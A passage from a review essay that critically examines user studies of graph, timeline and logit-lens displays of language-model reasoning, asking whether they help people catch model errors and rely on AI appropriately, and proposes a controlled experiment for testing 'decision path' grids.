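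*Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) warns that most people cannot reason properly about a purely abstract graph. Its experiment therefore gave participants twelve sets of arguments in ordinary language, each with a graph beside it, and compared their judgements with six formal rules for accepting arguments. Grounded semantics was one of the two rules that predicted the judgements best. This cautious rule first accepts arguments that nothing attacks, such as Carla's point about the museum, and then accepts any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments it has already accepted.

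Drawings may also bring people's judgements closer to the rules for graphs with numerical strengths. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic state this result in the title of a 2022 paper, which *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (2024) cites. But a reader who applies the rules perfectly to a false premise can still reach a false conclusion.

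Some reasoning has too few branches for arrows to help. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried three of their displays of DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning on four experts. They kept a timeline and a layout of nested boxes but dropped a graph of boxes and arrows, because three of the experts had stressed the need for a clear reading order and the graph's crossing lines gave no advantage over reading from left to right or top to bottom. Arrows seem better suited to an argument that weighs several options than to a sequence of steps.

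### Speed and effort

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, use a graph to combine the reasoning of several models. Four models each attempt a question three times. Another model splits the 12 attempts into steps, and the system merges steps that make the same claim. A fact with no premises gets a weight equal to the share of attempts that state it. For a step that rests on others, the weight is

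`W = share of attempts that attest the step × average weight of its best-supported set of premises`

If 8 of 12 attempts include a step and its best-supported premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 0.33. The method chooses the answer with the highest weight. A reader sees the best-supported path to each of two competing answers, with a note on every step such as "said by 8 of 12 attempts".

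Eighteen graduate students tried the graphs on questions about tax law, medicine and short stories. Each student answered two questions with the graph, two with the 12 full attempts and a vote count, and two with the transcript of a debate among the models. They had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and the step where the disagreeing attempts diverged.

| Format | Correct | Median minutes per question | Median effort, from 1 to 5 |
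|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 82% | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 12 attempts and vote count | 82% | 5.1 | 4 |
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 | 3 |

The students understood the reasoning about equally well in every format, but with only 72 answers per format, the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The graph took less effort than the 12 attempts (p = 0.015). The evidence that it was also faster is weaker (p = 0.06), although the paper's abstract states the speed advantage without qualification.

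Any time saved may also come mostly from having less to read, rather than from seeing the reasons drawn as a graph. Students with the graph saw two condensed paths and none of the original reasoning, while those with the vote count had 12 complete attempts to read. Parulekar and colleagues could have tested this by giving another group the same steps and counts as a written list.

Shortening a model's reasoning seems to help readers even without a graph. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four user studies, each with a different form of reasoning. Participants rated summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as easier to understand than the raw text, which they found more demanding and frustrating. These ratings don't show that the summaries helped anyone judge the answers more accurately.

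The main ReTrace study has the same problem. Its 18 participants understood DeepSeek-R1's reasoning more accurately, and reported less effort, when they used the timeline or the nested boxes than when they read the raw text. But both layouts included summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the raw text had none, so the benefit could have come from the summaries, the layout or both.

Readers of condensed reasoning also have to trust whatever condensed it. Parulekar and colleagues asked their volunteers to compare 30 extracted steps with the source text. They rated the steps fully grounded in the text 64 percent of the time, partly grounded 32 percent, and unsupported 3 percent. Someone who sees only the graph can't tell which steps were changed during extraction.

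The students' accuracy scores also don't measure how well they could tell whether an answer was right, which is the judgement that matters most to a user. Parulekar and colleagues never asked them this, although half of the majority answers were wrong.

### Finding errors

*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) presents a tool that draws a language model's written reasoning as a flowchart, including alternative lines of reasoning. The paper claims that the tool reduces cognitive load and improves error detection. Both claims are plausible, but the paper reports no comparison with text and no measure of mental effort or errors found. Its only evidence from users is preliminary feedback that about 90 percent of them were able to use the tool without assistance, and it doesn't give the number of users. Its other tests measure how reliably the software reads the model's output and how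 quickly it draws the chart.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, measured error detection directly. They randomly assigned students from two American universities to one of four formats and analysed results from 125. Each student checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, decided whether each was correct, and named the faulty step if it wasn't. The errors came from an existing collection with nine types, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused unit.

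Besides plain text, there were three interactive formats: text that revealed one step at a time, pseudo-code, and a graph that linked the quantities in the problem. All three also had a short summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Format | Judged right or wrong correctly | Named the faulty step | Average seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
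| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have scored 90 percent on right-or-wrong judgements, higher than the average in any group. A group could therefore have scored higher on these judgements just because its students were more suspicious.

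Naming the faulty step by luck is harder than guessing whether an answer is right, and people scored 19 points higher on this task with the graph than with plain text. This is the best evidence that an interactive display can help people find errors. However, people using interactive text without a graph also scored 13 points higher than those using plain text. In the right-or-wrong judgements, Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences among the three interactive formats. Colours, summaries and a slower presentation may account for most of the improvement.

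The response times are less informative. No format was significantly faster than another in the pairwise comparisons, although the abstract reports faster responses with interactive formats. The paper also gives the same overall test result, H = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for correct judgements, for naming the faulty step, and for time. Measures this different would almost never produce identical statistics, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors.

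Zhou and colleagues also suggest that their displays help people rely on the model more appropriately. But each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to distinguish careful readers from those who distrust every solution.

### Relying on the model only when it is right

The main Graphionale experiment comes closest to testing reliance. Wang and colleagues recruited people online and kept 204 who passed their attention checks. They randomly assigned each person to graphs or text, and to verbal or visual puzzles. In the verbal puzzles, participants used a timetable of someone's day to work out when that person could have gone to the park, put seven objects in order, or followed seven objects through a series of swaps. In the visual puzzles, they looked for the missing panel in a grid of shapes.

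Everyone answered 5 easy and 10 hard questions, each once before reading the AI's argument and once after. The AI's argument supported a wrong answer for 1 of the easy questions and 4 of the hard ones.

Wang and colleagues compared the graph with a much fairer baseline than the raw reasoning used in some other studies. They produced the comparison text from the same argument map as the graph, so it contained the same statements, and organised it under headings with bullet points. But the graph showed only short phrases until a participant pointed at a box, so the two groups still saw different amounts of text at once.

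The table shows how much higher or lower each result was with graphs. Behavioural differences are in percentage points, and differences in satisfaction and mental load are in rating points out of 7.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | about +3 | +18.6 |
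| Relied on the AI appropriately, over all questions | about +3 | −16.5 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Mental load | +0.53 | +0.94 |

The figures with "about" follow from the coefficients of Wang and colleagues' statistical model, and the paper does not list these differences as significant.

On verbal puzzles, the whole benefit came from the hard questions. With graphs, the share of wrong answers that people followed on these questions fell by 20 percentage points, and the share they corrected rose by 18 (p = 0.002 for both). With four such questions, the average participant followed about 0.8 fewer wrong answers. The combined results for easy and hard questions are less certain, because their p-values of 0.033 and 0.040 would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four measures.

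The paper's summary that graphs improve trust calibration on verbal tasks is somewhat generous. Appropriate reliance counts both the right answers people accept and the wrong ones they reject. On hard questions it rose by only 5.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.064). The AI was right on six of the ten hard questions, so such a small rise implies that people with graphs also rejected right answers about 4 points more often:

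`0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 4 ≈ 6 points`

Graphs therefore seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI's answers in general, and much more sceptical of the wrong ones. How useful this is depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were wrong on only one hard question in ten, the same changes would produce a net loss of 1.6 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4). The 4-point figure could be due to chance, and catching an error may matter more than accepting a right answer. Even so, an experiment in which a third of the AI's answers are wrong will tend to make any display that raises suspicion look more useful than it would be with a more accurate AI.

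On visual puzzles, graphs made people worse at judging when to rely on the model, for both easy and hard questions. Wang and colleagues think the graphs made people feel they understood the reasoning without checking it, so flawed reasoning seemed more credible than it should have. People corrected errors 23 points less often, which fits this explanation. But they also rejected right answers 19 points more often, which looks more like confusion than misplaced trust.

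Their other explanation accounts for both kinds of mistake. People have to look at the shapes to check a visual puzzle, but the graph turned those shapes into statements that readers had to translate back into a picture. People who read the text version also asked for markings on the puzzle itself. Wang and colleagues caution that their result might not hold for drawings other than argument graphs, such as highlights on the original image.

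### When people prefer the less useful format

In this experiment, people liked graphs more on the puzzles where graphs did harm. Graphs helped with verbal puzzles, but participants rated them lower than text for usability, learning and satisfaction. With visual puzzles, participants found graphs more engaging and more helpful, but made worse decisions with them. They also spent less time on each visual puzzle when they had a graph, 28.2 seconds against 36.7. Time spent on verbal puzzles did not differ.

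People may have disliked the graphs partly because the graphs made the AI's mistakes easier to see. Among people who used graphs for verbal puzzles, 22.8 percent tied their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was accurate, compared with 5.9 percent for visual puzzles. One complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic."

Other studies did not find this conflict. Students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were most satisfied with the graph and found the most errors with it. In the Reasoning Consensus study, 14 of 18 students preferred the graph for future use, but their accuracy was about the same in every format. Those studies compared graphs with plain text or long transcripts, whereas Graphionale was compared with text that was already well organised. People can therefore prefer a format whether they perform better, the same or worse with it,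 so developers can't use satisfaction ratings instead of testing people's decisions.

The benefit also depended on the reader. Wang and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Graphs reduced high scorers' reliance on wrong answers to verbal puzzles by 19.5 points but did not reliably change low scorers' reliance. High scorers also gave the graphs lower ratings. Across both types of puzzle, the higher people scored, the more graphs increased their rejection of right answers.

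### Arguments written for a chosen answer

For each argument in Graphionale, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a question and an answer and told it to argue for that answer. When they tested the system, they produced wrong arguments by choosing an incorrect option at random, so the model was defending an assigned answer that it might never have given itself.

Such defences tend to contain visible flaws. Two coders examined 60 of them and found missing evidence in 17 percent, false evidence in 43 percent and invalid conclusions in 50 percent. Some had more than one of these flaws. The same flaws were almost absent from 120 arguments for correct answers. For the experiment, Wang and colleagues selected wrong arguments with a similar mixture of flaws, so participants could find problems if they looked carefully.

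People may find it much harder to spot a model's own factual errors. Suppose a model states that Barack Obama was born in Chicago and validly concludes that he was born in Illinois. The graph would show a true premise that Chicago is in Illinois, a false premise that Obama was born in Chicago, and a correct arrow from each to the conclusion. A reader who didn't already know that Obama was born in Honolulu would have no reason to object.

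The puzzles in Graphionale and the mathematics problems in Zhou and colleagues' study contained all the information needed to check an argument. A graph can help a reader compare each step with the question, but it can't supply a missing fact about Obama or Zhangzhou. Researchers could test how much this matters by repeating the comparison on factual questions, using a model's naturally occurring wrong answers. They could also give some participants links to sources, to see whether a graph helps people decide which premise to look up.

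## Do pictures of a model's internal states help people understand it?

Readers of a graph of written reasons can at least look up a statement and check it. Latent debate's grid contains only colours, and readers first have to learn what they stand for. Chen and colleagues write that the supporting and attacking arguments can be "visualized and understood" and the decision path "visualized and explained". They don't report showing a grid to any users, and they state in their paper's checklist that the work does not involve human subjects.

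The nearest evidence comes from people who used the logit lens directly, and from older experiments with charts and simpler models.

### Thirteen philosophy students and the logit lens

Before building PatchLens, their tool for non-experts, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students worked through a Python tutorial that applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the Zhangzhou example, and then explored a question of their own.

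The output was a heatmap with layers along one axis and tokens along the other. Ten of the 13 students said they were "slightly" or "not at all" familiar with heatmaps, and participants had trouble connecting the plot to the running total a model keeps for each token. Latent debate's grids have the same two axes but use two colours instead of a different word in every cell. The colours are easier to take in, but they don't help someone who can't tell what a row or column represents.

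Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise saw signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student gave the model a list that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, and ended with "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several readings before the final layer, where the top prediction was "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". The student was "not sure" how to draw firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour from such results, though they could be read as a stereotype appearing in earlier layers and then disappearing. A decision path is also hard to generalise from, because each grid describes only one claim.

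Some students wanted to change the model as well as look at it. One called the logit lens "only a partial view", and several came up with the idea of an intervention on their own, to test whether the model uses what the lens shows. Several others didn't feel able to judge the technique, and either gave no opinion or said they trusted it because of conversations with the workshop's leaders rather than because of the output. People who see a coloured grid in an app wouldn't have those conversations.

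Some students became more confident that they could explain how a model produces text, but those who had been most confident at the start became less so. Lincroft and colleagues see the drop as a healthy correction, because those students were making competent observations. That is plausible, but surveys and field notes can't show whether their understanding improved.

### PatchLens against a lesson on architecture

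PatchLens runs in a web browser and needs no programming. Each cell of its grid shows the top-ranked word for one token at one layer. Clicking a cell opens a longer list, and dragging it onto another prompt's grid performs activation patching.

Ten other philosophy students tried the first version. The nine who rated its usability gave it an average of 51.9 out of 100, below the benchmark of 68 for an acceptable tool. Several also forgot the difference between reading a state and patching it, although an instructor had just explained both. This is worrying for latent debate because a reader who forgets this difference will probably take a blue cell as proof that the state influenced the answer.

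Lincroft and colleagues then went online to recruit adults with no formal AI training, and randomly assigned each to one of two tools. They analysed the results of 61 participants. The comparison tool, Transformer Explainer, is an interactive lesson on the components of GPT-2, a small language model. After the session, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions, rated their own understanding and wrote comments.

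| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mentioned trouble interpreting the display | 38% | 24% |
| Mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background | 9% | 45% |

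The knowledge test results are too uncertain to show which tool taught people more. PatchLens users answered an average of 1.22 fewer questions correctly than users of the other tool, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 2.2 questions, or 17 percentage points. The gap also shrank to 0.54 questions when the researchers put back six people they had excluded, mostly for altering their answers to get into the study.

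One question accounted for a quarter of the original gap. Three of its four answers, including the correct one, mentioned the model's "weights", a word that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in PatchLens's guided lessons. Lincroft and colleagues therefore interpret the inconclusive result as evidence about the test, since someone who understands an idea but doesn't know the field's word for it can get the same score as someone who doesn't understand it. This is a fair criticism of that question, but when the question was excluded, PatchLens users still scored 0.91 points lower out of 12, and the interval still included zero.

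A bigger limitation is that the test's questions are about language models in general, such as what text a chatbot receives in a long conversation or why a model can take in only so much text. No question covers what a cell in the grid means or what a model will answer next, so someone could become very good at reading hidden states with PatchLens without scoring any higher.

Two of the questions test whether people can tell a confident model from a correct one, which does bear on how they judge answers. This was one of the topics where PatchLens users scored lowest and most overrated their understanding. The researchers didn't test the difference statistically because there were so few questions on the topic.

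The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Trying new inputs is a sensible way to learn how a model behaves, but PatchLens encouraged it more. Each PatchLens lesson suggested that users try a prompt of their own, and the grid stays empty until someone runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already in place. Many PatchLens users also reused the form of a question from the lessons with different content. Twelve, for instance, wrote factual prompts such as "the capital of australia is", which resemble the lessons' examples about landmarks.

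PatchLens users reported less mental demand than users of the other tool (p = 0.009), mainly because more of them gave low ratings. Ten of the 32 PatchLens users rated the demand below 7, compared with 2 of the 29 others. But more than a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble understanding what the grid's rows, cells or values meant.

One user liked seeing "all of the possibilities the AI ran through". The comment is roughly right if it refers to the list of likely next words, but too strong if it refers to the words in the earlier layers, which the model may never have used. Lincroft and colleagues tried to prevent such misreadings by explaining each view's limits beside it, and they concede that this version only partly succeeds.

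### Feeling that one understands

PatchLens users rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did, but they answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 percent for the other group. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But self-ratings may still be a poor way to compare displays, because a display can change how clear things feel without changing what people know.

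This makes a recent experiment on adding text to charts hard to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts from common explanation methods. The charts show how inputs affect the output of conventional prediction models, for example which facts about a patient raise a predicted risk of death. They don't show hidden states. Everyone rated each chart once by itself and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

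When people had the text, their agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model gave similar results. The increases were larger for people who rarely used explanation tools.

However, participants only had to say that they understood. They did not have to read a value from a chart, predict an output or find a wrong prediction. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an "illusion" of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks where the stakes are high. The self-reports also warrant caution because about 59 percent of participants said they used explanation tools at least once a week, which seems high for people recruited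 online and suggests that some misunderstood the question.

The text also did more than explain the charts, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include relevant improvements in accuracy and to end with how the chart helps real users. One chart was a heat map of a circuit board with a suspected defect. Its explanation ended with a statement that such heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That is a reason to use the heat map, but it doesn't explain how the model found the defect. Perceived understanding rose more for this chart than for any other, by 0.53 points. Showing some participants only the sentence about accuracy would show how much of the increase came from praise for the heat map.

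Almost all of the increase in trust, 0.24 of 0.26 points, was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues suggest that people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood them. But people gave both ratings after looking at the same page, so a good general impression of the text could also have raised both. The experiment also can't show whether the added trust was deserved.

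A caption could have the same effect on a decision path. For example, the caption "The middle layers were divided, but the upper layers settled on True" would make a grid feel much clearer, even if the logit lens results were wrong in every cell of the middle layers.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports an older set of experiments on what people could do with a transparent model. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, and others saw the model as a black box. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight.

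The comparison was unusually well controlled because everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

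People who saw the numbers inside the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, which is the kind of understanding a decision path should provide. But they didn't follow the model's advice more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped. People who could see inside the model were also less likely to correct its two large mistakes.

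Too much information seems to be the reason. In another of the experiments, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the clear model's disadvantage practically disappeared. People with the clear models also corrected mistakes better when they had to estimate the price before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues later reanalyzed their first two experiments and found that participants with the clear eight-feature model did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than their main results.

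The regression display showed the model's actual numbers, so it was perfectly faithful, but it still made mistakes harder to catch. Latent debate's grid is a surrogate for a far more complicated model, and it has up to 186 cells, compared with the regression's eight numbers. A version that marked three or four unusual cells might work better than the full grid, if someone could establish which cells are worth marking.

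People with technical training can still misread such displays. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. More experience may help. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, interviewed and observed 23 data scientists, and found that novices used interpretable models out of curiosity, while experts aimed for efficiency and were more cautious. Both studies concern conventional machine learning, not the hidden states of language models.

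Even a correct account of how a model works may not improve people's decisions. In a 2025 experiment cited by Lincroft and colleagues, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave people a short explanation of how a chatbot works and what its limitations are. The explanation didn't reduce how often people adopted wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore right ones more often.

### An experiment for decision paths

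The apartment experiments are a good model for testing decision paths. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. Everyone would see a claim and Llama 3.1 8B's answer to it. One group would see nothing else, the second would also see the probability the model gave to its answer, the third would see the real grid, and the fourth would see a false grid. Each group would first practise on ten claims, learning after each one whether the answer was right, so that people could work out for themselves which patterns mattered.

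In the first task, participants would study several claims of one type with their displays, then predict Llama's answers to new claims of that type without any display. If they saw the grid for a new claim, they could predict the answer from the colour of the top right cell alone, which matches Llama's answer about 84 percent of the time.

The choice of new claims matters just as much. Llama gets nearly all simple claims about cities right, so anyone who knows some geography could predict its answers without understanding the model. It also seems to say True to most claims in the other datasets, so always guessing True could score well. To prevent this, the new claims should be split equally among true claims it accepts, true claims it rejects, false claims it accepts and false claims it rejects. Always guessing True would then score 50 percent, and so would always guessing that Llama is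 right. Finding enough true claims that Llama rejects may require a large pool of candidates.

In the second task, participants would see two claims at once, both of which Llama had called true, and choose the one it got wrong. Distrusting every answer wouldn't help them, because they would have to pick one of the two. The share of correct choices would also be directly comparable with a detector's AUROC, which is based on the same kind of pairs. The claims should be obscure, such as Chen and colleagues' example that Generali Group has its headquarters in Switzerland, because many people would judge a claim about whether spiders can walk on water by what they already know.

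Shuffling the cells of a real grid to make a false one would change how much disagreement the grid seems to contain. Suppose the lowest 15 layers of a grid are red and the 16 above them are blue. Only one of the graph's 185 arrows then joins cells of different colours, but about 93 would after a random shuffle. People who think that mixed colours mean a wrong answer would distrust nearly every shuffled grid, so the real grids would look better by comparison than they are.

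A fairer control is to swap in the real grid of another claim that Llama answered the same way with about the same confidence. If people spot as many mistakes with swapped grids as with the correct ones, the colours give them no useful information about the particular claim. If they also say they understand the model better with swapped grids than with no display, the grids make them feel they understand it without helping them do so. The group shown the probability provides a second test, because a grid that helps no more than a single number isn't worth learning to read.

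With 20 pairs of claims per person and 100 people per group, the experiment could probably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points between two groups in the second task. This assumes individual scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points. The pairs should come from a pool of several hundred claims so that a few unusual ones don't skew the result.

Chen and colleagues' detection results suggest roughly how well people could spot mistakes from the grids. Someone who follows the caption and picks the grid with more boundaries between red and blue as the mistake would be right about 58 percent of the time, based on the AUROC for the number of attacks. Someone who could judge by eye how widely the strengths vary would be right about 77 percent of the time, but that requires comparing shades across 186 cells in two grids. The model's probability might not be a strong alternative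 on these datasets, because the strength of the top right argument, which should roughly follow the model's final confidence, had an average AUROC of only 0.58.

Researchers could therefore split the group with real grids in two. They would give one half the caption's advice and tell the other half to look for large differences in shade, especially in the middle layers. If the second half did clearly better, the grids would contain information people can use, and the current caption would be directing them to the wrong feature.
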